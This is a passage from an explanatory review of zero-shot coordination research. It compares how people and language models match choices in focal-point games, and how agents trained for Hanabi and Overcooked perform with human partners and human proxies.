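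The score is the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score 1. In Amsterdam, people scored 1.12 when they simply picked an option and 1.85 when they tried to coordinate. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.20 and 2.18. With five options, a score of 2.18 means that two people match 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random answers. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Its score rose from 1.46 for picking to 4.33 for coordinating, so 87 per cent of pairs matched, mostly on money.

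### Why able reasoners might agree

Some coordination problems have a single best solution that anyone who understands the problem can work out. In the ten-lever game, that solution is to pull the tenth lever. Able reasoners should agree on it for the same reason they agree on a sum. When several solutions remain, the reasoners could apply general principles, such as payoff dominance (prefer the outcome that gives everyone the highest payoff) and then simplicity.

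In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a stronger principle, superrationality. A superrational player assumes that anyone equally rational who faces the same problem will reach the same answer, so it compares only outcomes in which everyone answers alike. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but a superrational player cooperates because mutual cooperation scores higher than mutual defection. Similarly, if matching on lever A earns 2 points and matching on lever B earns 1, superrational players pull A, even though a player who expected the other to pull B would do better to pull B.

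Sugden's team reasoning gives the same answer without assuming that the players think identically. It also explains why people choose the odd one out. If three squares are blue and one is red, players who follow the rule "choose the red one" always match, even if nobody likes red. A cognitive hierarchy predicts instead that people choose what they expect others to like. The Amsterdam results give some support to team reasoning. When people tried to coordinate, they shifted towards options that lacked a feature all the others had, according to Aharon and colleagues' classification of the answers with GPT-5.2.

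AI agents may also agree because they are similar. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. They point out that the similarity can come from a shared base model or from separately arriving at similar solutions.

### Why they might not

These principles compare options by their features, so they can't choose between options that tie exactly, such as identical levers. Simplicity is an unreliable tie-break because it depends on the language of description, as Goyal and Janssen's "tottom" example showed. Theorists often measure an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most the length of a translator between them. That hardly matters for a very complicated object, but if the translator takes 1,000 bits and two competing conventions take about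 10 bits each, the choice of language can make either one the simpler.

The game with the cat and the dog has this problem. A natural rule is to pair the animals with the states of the light in order. A player who lists the states as "on, off" pairs the cat with "on", while one who thinks of off and on as 0 and 1 pairs the cat with "off". A player who reads the rules in German may put the dog first, because *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

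More reasoning can also make coordination worse. If two players have just mismatched on two levers, a player who gives no thought to the partner stays on the same lever. A player who thinks one step ahead expects the partner to stay, and switches. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects the partner to switch, and stays. Players who think equally far ahead therefore miss again, and two players match only if one takes an odd number of steps and the other an even number. Hayler and colleagues describe a real case in which two Waymo robotaxis met at a narrow passage and each kept trying to let the other through. Superrational players would see that neither has a reason to take a different role and would toss coins.

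### Models and people on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues asked more than 20 language models the 28 questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The table compares people with three 70-billion-parameter Llama models from Meta and two 72-billion-parameter Qwen models from Alibaba. The researchers pooled the answers within each model family.

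| | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models matched at least as often as people, but apparently for a different reason. Trying to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. It raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29, because they were already giving similar answers without being asked to match. Most of their success therefore seems to come from sampling the same or closely related models repeatedly. When the researchers pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people clearly did better than the pool on the Nottingham questions that involved guessing or coordinating.

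People and models also found different options salient. Asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people who tried to coordinate mostly chose Florida. Without further guidance, the models tended to choose whichever option came first in the shuffled list. When instructed to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada, and scored 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88. But a model that chooses Ontario doesn't match a person who chooses Florida. Across the experiments, a mixed pool of people and GPT-oss-120B matched less often than people alone.

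One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, several of which could be the odd one out. People who guessed what others had picked mostly chose 2000, the only year that doesn't begin with 19. Models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime. When the researchers told GPT-oss-120B to answer as someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

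That instruction about the city raised scores in every comparison between people and the two model families. In Nottingham, the Llama models went from 2.50 to 2.66 and the Qwen models from 2.14 to 2.31. But it also told the models where their partner came from, so they no longer succeeded without help. Such shared information matters because, as Aharon and colleagues show, two players choose the same option if they rank options by the same measure of salience and break ties with the same random numbers. If their measures differ, each may rank the other's favourite last. The shared random numbers serve the same purpose as the shared tie-breaking function that Treutlein and colleagues proposed.

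### Similar scores, different habits

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two neutral letters stood for the options in each game, and their order changed at random. In coordination games, the models made the same choice as the other player in 62% to 85% of rounds. Affonso describes this as convergence because the rates varied little between developers.

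However, similar scores don't show that two models would choose the same option. A model that always picks J and one that always picks F could both score well with partners who follow them, yet never match each other. The coordination category also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants to mismatch, and a stag hunt, in which matching on the poorer option counts as much as matching on the better one. In most games, players had ten or more rounds and saw the full history, so the scores mix success on first meeting with later learning.

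The models differed much more in games about cooperation, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. These two models faced different mixes of opponents, but Gemini 3 Flash, which Affonso tested in the same way as GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot experiments.

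The models' play in the last of ten rounds shows that they follow different principles. A player who knows that the game is about to end has no later reward to protect and should defect. Knowing this, both players should also defect in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. GPT-5 Nano played almost this way, cooperating less than 2.7 per cent of the time in every round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. All three can presumably follow the argument for defecting, but they don't all act on it.

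### Programs that don't agree on a code

Hayler and colleagues tested first meetings more directly by asking five models, each from a different developer, to write programs for both players in several games (Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). They told each model that its programs would be paired with programs written by others. The table gives the average scores and the score that players can guarantee without any convention.

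| Game | Score without a convention | One program plays both roles | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten rounds of a similar signalling game | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Card game with two equally good codes | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Card game with one best code | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |

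In the card games, one player sees a card numbered 1 or 2 and chooses A, B or C, and the partner responds. Choosing B guarantees 8 points if the partner responds sensibly, while A and C can serve as a code for the card, which earns 10 points if both players use the same code. When the two codes were equally good, programs from all five developers nearly always used A for card 1 and C for card 2. A method such as other-play would have chosen B for the 8 points. But when only the opposite code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, always earned 10, some programs kept the alphabetical one, and programs from different models averaged less than they could have guaranteed.

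Alphabetical order therefore competes with payoff dominance instead of breaking ties after it. In another game, one lever had a payoff of 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the lever with the higher payoff, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, so their choices never match even though each follows a sensible principle.

Models that chose their own moves during play had the same problem. In one game with the cat and the dog, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that nothing favoured either code and then switched on the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that a light works as a warning and guessed "dog".

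Giving both players a principle worked better. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short instruction to avoid codes or roles that could just as well be reversed. When four models played each other with this instruction, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5, because Alice always removed the wall. Without it, the pairings averaged about 3.3, although each pairing played only five games. The instruction lowered scores in the ten-round signalling game, where players have time to build a code. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast scored 95.8 without the instruction and 50 with it.

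### Same model, same text or better reasoning

Agreement could come from using the same model, learning from the same text, or reasoning well. Comparing programs from the same model with programs from different models helps test the first explanation. In the game with the cat and the dog, GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with one another but −3.03 with programs from other models, so GPT-5.2 had a stable preference that others didn't share. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such preference, and its programs averaged −7.50 with one another. Each same-model average is based on only three pairs of programs.

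Hayler and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.2 its partner was a copy of itself made coordination worse, although this should help if copies can be relied on to make the same choices, as a superrational player would assume. The model removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases before it was told this, but in only about 5 per cent afterwards. It then switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not learn from the light which animal was there. The model acted as if its copy would find the same choices natural, but its own sense of what was natural was inconsistent.

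The evidence on whether better reasoning helps models coordinate is mixed. Qwen3-14B, a small model, removed the wall over 95 per cent of the time, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always switched on the light. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's score from 3.23 to 0.86, but the share of games in which Claude Opus 5 removed the wall rose from 0 to 74 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Aharon and colleagues found no clear gain from more reasoning in GPT-oss models. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across generations of OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across generations of Google's Flash models. Hayler and colleagues cite another study in which stronger models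 scored higher with one another in Hanabi.

Scrambling the names removes cues that models could have learned from the same text. Hayler and colleagues had pairs of copies of the same model pull five identical levers for ten rounds, with a separate random numbering for each player. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 matches and Grok 4.1 Fast 6.08, compared with 2 for players who pull at random. Their success must come mainly from using the history of play. If player 1 always repeats its first lever and player 2 copies it, they average 9.2, so the models fell well short of the best they could do. The programs that models wrote to play this game gave puzzling results. Claude Opus 4.5's programs scored 2.27 when one program played both roles but 9.18 when two separate programs met, so they are poor evidence about the causes of agreement.

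Replacing "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light also changed the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often, and Qwen3-14B removed it less often. This suggests that cues from text affect behaviour even when they should be irrelevant. Nobody has paired a player who reads the rules in English with one who reads them in German, which would test whether the players still agree when their cues differ.

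No experiment has fully separated the effect of shared training text from that of reasoning ability. Doing so would require equally capable models trained on text with little overlap, playing games with and without scrambled names. Developers train on much of the same text, so agreement between their models can't show that reasoning alone produced it. Many pairings of strong models also remain untested. Affonso's nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, and Hayler and colleagues tested models from different developers, playing through text, on only a few games. Developers have since released stronger models, which may find more of the solutions that reasoning can identify. Reasoning can't raise the chance of a match when models choose once among tied options with scrambled names, so if the stronger models agreed more often there, they would have to be sharing some other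 cue.

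## Hanabi and Overcooked with human partners

Language models from different developers may agree on a code because they learned from much of the same text. People also share a background, and many researchers who study zero-shot coordination want machines that can work with people. A designer could therefore require only that an agent work with people it has never met, rather than with every possible partner.

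### Why people are an easier target

Suppose ten levers give the same reward and stand in a row that everyone sees from the same side. A designer asks 100 people to pull the lever they think a stranger would pull, and 60 pull the leftmost. An agent that always pulls the leftmost lever should then match about 60 per cent of new people, give or take 10 points, while an agent that pulls at random should match 10 per cent. The sample supplies a prior over people's strategies, so the designer doesn't have to list every possible strategy or defend a prior over them. This method doesn't work for arbitrary partners, because they are not a population that can be sampled.

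People's conventions also break ties that reasoning can't. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Robots from separate training runs may swerve to different sides, but a designer who wants them to avoid colliding with people can observe which side people choose.

Success is also easier to measure, because the designer can pair the agent with new people and compare their scores with those of two people playing together.

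### The two games

In Hanabi, the players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they add. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the colour or number of another player's cards, discards a card, or plays one. Each hint uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, and discarding a card restores one. A third wrong play ends the game with a score of zero. Because hints are limited, players try to use conventions to convey more than a hint's literal content. For example, the same hint may mean "play this card" or "don't discard this card", depending on the card's position in the hand.

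In the research version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Three kitchens come up repeatedly. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless they go round the same way. Counter Circuit is a loop around a long counter, where cooks can carry onions around the counter or pass them across it. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone.

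### A few observations, then a model of people

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used a little observed behaviour to steer self-play towards a group's existing convention. In one of their games, ten agents drive around a grid and lose points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Lerer and Peysakhovich then rewarded agents during self-play for agreeing with recorded moves from the group they were about to join. Twenty recorded moves, two for each driver, were enough for the agents to learn which side that group drove on. An agent that only imitated those 20 moves drove badly.

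The agent learns how to drive through self-play and learns from the observations which driving convention the others follow. In another of the paper's games, a speaker with 20 available symbols tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes that give each landmark its own symbol, but a listener who has seen the symbols for two landmarks can infer that any other symbol means the third. Listeners trained only by imitation still did badly with hundreds of observations, because they also had to learn from those observations how to reach the landmark.

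Observations can even lead agents to a better convention than they would find alone. When two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each, no pair trained by self-play learned to hunt the stag. Agents given some recorded moves from hunters often did. But all the partners in these experiments were other programs, and the method assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium, which beginners at Overcooked may not do.

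Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the Overcooked test and dropped that assumption. They point out that self-play works in chess or Go partly because an opponent's mistake helps the agent, whereas in a shared task a partner's mistake hurts both of them, especially if the agent relied on the partner to play well.

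"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" used between 12 and 17 recorded games played by pairs of people in each of five Overcooked kitchens. The games were split into two halves, and an imitation model was trained on each. A new agent practised with one model, and the other stood in for people in tests. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but far worse with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with an imitation model did much better with the stand-in than they did.

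Sixty people recruited online then each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also beat pairs of people. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually went round in one particular direction and kept bumping into their human partner until the partner gave way. The agent trained with the human model sometimes led and sometimes followed.

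A rival explanation is that practising with a clumsy partner helps by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), the gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked comes mostly from agents meeting situations they never saw in training. If so, a good Overcooked score reflects an agent's experience more than its ability to settle on a convention with a stranger, and Hanabi is the harder test.

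### Artificial Hanabi players made from human games

Testing with people is slow and expensive, and different research groups can't recruit the same people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies, artificial players meant to play like people, and let other researchers test their agents with these proxies over the internet.

The researchers started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. All the players used the H-Group conventions, a written collection of techniques that players learn and combine. The researchers first trained networks to predict a person's next move from everything that person had seen in the game. The networks copied people well but failed in unusual positions. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives and scored zero about 70 per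 cent of the time.

In the second step, the imitators trained by self-play, with a penalty for drifting from their original behaviour. Training gave weight 1 − *λ* to the ordinary self-play objective and weight *λ* to the KL divergence between the imitator's move probabilities and the new policy's. The finished proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in the two-player game and 20.88 and 21.21 in the three-player game, while the people in the collection averaged about 23 in both.

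Dizdarević and colleagues also varied *λ* to test how much the penalty matters. The table covers 5,000 two-player games that each agent played with a copy of itself. The last column shows how often the agent's preferred move matched the human player's in games it had not trained on. The pure imitator matched the human move 67.4 per cent of the time.

| Weight on staying close to human play (*λ*) | Perfect games | Games with a score of zero | Human moves predicted |
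|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

Without the penalty, an agent that began as a good imitation of people forgot most of their conventions during self-play. It played well with a copy of itself but badly with the imitator it came from. A moderate penalty produced an agent that was stronger than the imitator and compatible with it. At *λ* = 0.13, the average self-play score was 23.42, compared with 19.53 for the imitator.

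The challenge itself gives outsiders little human data. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 games, about 2 per cent of the collection, and kept the rest private. Each entrant plays 1,000 games with the proxies. These are the average scores the researchers published in June 2025 for a first set of methods:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
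| Best response to an imitator | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Best response to a population of self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions in words | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
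| Imitation only | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Best response to an imitator* | *Whole collection* | *22.59* | *18.80* |
| *Proxies with each other* | *Whole collection* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

The best two-player entry was off-belief learning, which keeps agents from inventing private codes and uses no human games. It scored within 1.6 points of an agent that had practised with a model trained on the whole collection of human games. The same kind of agent did worse than off-belief learning when it had only the released games. In two-player Hanabi, then, agents that use human data begin to outperform off-belief learning somewhere between about a thousand and a hundred thousand games.

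DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, nearly doubled its two-player score after reading a description of the conventions, but its three-player score hardly changed. It played only 100 games, and developers have since released much stronger models, so its scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

Predicting people's moves turned out to be a different skill from playing with them. The pure imitator predicted people's moves better than any other entry but had the lowest score in both versions of the game. An imitator copies what people do with partners who rarely make strange moves, so after it makes a strange move itself, it has few examples to copy.

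### One partner in very many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary kitchens might have to learn general ways of sharing a space, and that people might use the same ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agent trains only by self-play, with no human data, in a newly generated kitchen each time. The generator can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens.

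Jha and colleagues first tried the method on a grid with two goal squares, where two agents score only if they go to different squares. Ordinary self-play agents from separate runs often fail to coordinate here. They moved the starting points and goals at random in every game. Agents trained this way in separate runs scored 0.931 together on a grid that none had trained on, where a perfect response to the partner would have scored 0.955.

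Jha and colleagues gave each method 3 billion steps of training in Overcooked. Their own agent had never seen the kitchen used for the test, while the rival methods had trained in it. Their agent still had the highest average cross-play score across the five standard kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, the rivals scored zero. Jha and colleagues think that an agent trained in one kitchen learns a sequence of actions, such as "go to the third square and pick up whatever is there", rather than learning that soup needs onions.

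In the human study, 40 people played in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent scored higher with them than an agent trained with a population of partners did, but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchen. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's moves. People still rated the new agent a better partner than E3T. They found it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it bumped into them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of a partner's way lowers the score when that partner has a poor plan.

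Training in varied kitchens does not settle every choice between equally good actions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several agents by Jha and colleagues' method. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some of the agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The agents also played a grid version of the lever game, in which two agents must stand on the same one of two goals. They did well in new layouts with a familiar partner but lost much of their score with an unfamiliar one.

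Zhang and colleagues therefore used six such agents as training partners, each saved at an early, a middle and a late stage of its training, and trained a new agent with all of them in many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard without predicting the partner. In a study of 73 people, who each played with every type of agent, the new agent scored highest in both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and people rated it the most adaptable. The study didn't include E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agent, so it doesn't show whether the new agent beats E3T.

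### Good scores without much teamwork

The machine may get credit for work that its human partner mostly did. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) counted how often one cook's action made the other's possible. Putting an onion on the counter counts if the partner picks it up and it ends up in a delivered soup, but passing it back and forth doesn't.

After a pilot with five students, the study paired 31 others with four types of agent built for zero-shot coordination. In Forced Coordination, teams averaged between 7 and 12 useful handovers, and the number of handovers correlated with the score at 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where each cook can work alone, teams averaged fewer than two, and the correlation was 0.19. When people in Counter Circuit offered the agents something, the agents ignored it between 70 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the type.

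A soup earns 20 points whether one cook makes it or two, so ignoring a handover is not always a failure. In Counter Circuit, two of the agent types each scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves, one with about ten useful handovers and the other with about two. With human partners, the first type scored 76 and the second 41. These scores fit the idea that an agent which accepts help copes better with strangers, but four types of agent are too few to establish it. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for useful handovers, agents made more of them during training without losing points. The researchers have not yet tested those agents with people.

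For this goal, a designer has to decide whether "working well with people" means delivering many soups, being a pleasant partner or really dividing the labour. In Jha and colleagues' study, the first two criteria had different winners.

### People who differ and people who adapt

The strongest reason to doubt the goal is that people differ as partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in Coordination Ring. The convention that plain self-play finds suited them in only half of the situations where conventions call for different moves. An agent that had learned several conventions did better with them than an expert human partner. People also want things that the score doesn't include. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers kitchens with tomatoes as well as onions. A person may like making tomato soup,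 and an agent that adds an onion to the pot spoils it, because a mixed soup scores nothing.

Human partners also vary in skill. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games, and most human-agent teams scored below teams of two agents. The researchers attribute this to differences in the players' experience with Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues' agent partly adapts to such differences. When its partner seems competent, it starts filling a second pot and relies on the partner to help. When the partner seems to be a beginner, it finishes the soup that is nearly ready. Its estimates of people's skill loosely matched their self-reported experience.

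Cultural differences in these games appear to be unstudied. The participants were mostly online workers or, in Biswas and colleagues' study, students aged 18 to 31 at one university. A designer can sample the people the agent will serve, but that narrows the goal again. If 70 per cent of them go round the ring clockwise, an agent that always does the same will clash with the rest. An agent that waits to see which way its partner turns can adapt to either direction, unless the partner is waiting too.

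People also adapt while they play. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learned where their self-play partners would go and kept out of the way. They think this is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the imitation model, which can't learn. Human adaptability makes the task easier because the person can do some of the coordinating. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because recordings of two people playing together don't show how a person will behave after a few minutes with an agent that doesn't adapt. Carroll and colleagues propose recording new games with each version of the agent and retraining the human model on them.

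Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem about adaptive partners still applies to people in principle, because it does not exclude a human partner who demands ever more patience. In practice, few people would refuse a good arrangement for 500 rounds and then accept it, but a designer who relies on this is making an assumption about human behavior that does not come from game theory.

### Proxies and the limits of imitation

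A model used in place of a human partner can mislead in ways that a person wouldn't. When Carroll and colleagues had a planning program plan with one imitation model and tested it with another, the program and its new partner got stuck in loops. In the Overcooked layouts Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, their human model was poor, and the agent trained with it had little or no advantage with real people.

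The Hanabi proxies are based on much more data. They give hints about as often as people do, and in one game that Dizdarević and colleagues checked move by move, 88 per cent of the moves followed the H-Group conventions. But the proxies' first choice matches the human move only 63 per cent of the time with two players and about 44 per cent with three. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because several moves may be equally sensible. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the proxies still need testing with real people. Even if they pass, they represent enthusiasts who have studied a particular set of conventions, and casual players would probably interpret many hints differently.

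Proxies are still useful for comparing methods. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with people as with their proxy, though it was weaker. An agent that scores 10 with the Hanabi proxies is unlikely to do well with the people they imitate, but one that scores 21 might not do well either.

An agent that only imitates people is roughly limited to human performance. One that learns the best response to people can do better than them, as Carroll and colleagues' agent did in some kitchens, but it still depends on its partners' conventions. If everyone in a group matches on a lever worth 1 point and ignores one worth 2, a newcomer who gets a single pull should choose the 1-point lever. With more pulls, the newcomer could try to lead the group to the better lever, as the ConventionPlay agent does with its simulated partners.

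### A model of people or a method like theirs

Designing an agent for human partners assumes a prior over partners, so Wolpert's objection to unsupported priors applies here too. But designers can check this prior against the people the agent actually plays with. If the agent is instead paired with another company's software, the human data may be useless. As in the kitchen experiments with a fixed set of partners, the agent is robust only relative to the group its designers had in mind.

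Treutlein and colleagues also want agents that can work with people, but they look for general principles behind the way people coordinate rather than learning a separate policy for each game from recordings. Such a method would work in games that nobody has played yet. Carroll and colleagues had to record people in each of their five kitchens, and even with the whole Hanabi collection, an agent would learn nothing about Overcooked.

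Off-belief learning and Jha and colleagues' agents are the best evidence that zero-shot coordination with people is feasible, since both did fairly well with people or human-like players without any human data. Other-play is evidence of the difficulty, since it averaged 13.91 with the two-player proxies although it follows a principle that sounds just as reasonable. Researchers could not tell from the principles alone which would suit people, and found out by testing. Picking a method because it did well with people also uses human data, although very little.

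Some ties can't be broken by a principle alone. In the two-round lever game, a human-like method would have to repeat or switch according to what people do. Lerer and Peysakhovich's results suggest that a designer could learn what people do from a few observations, as long as the agent had already learned the rest of the game by itself.
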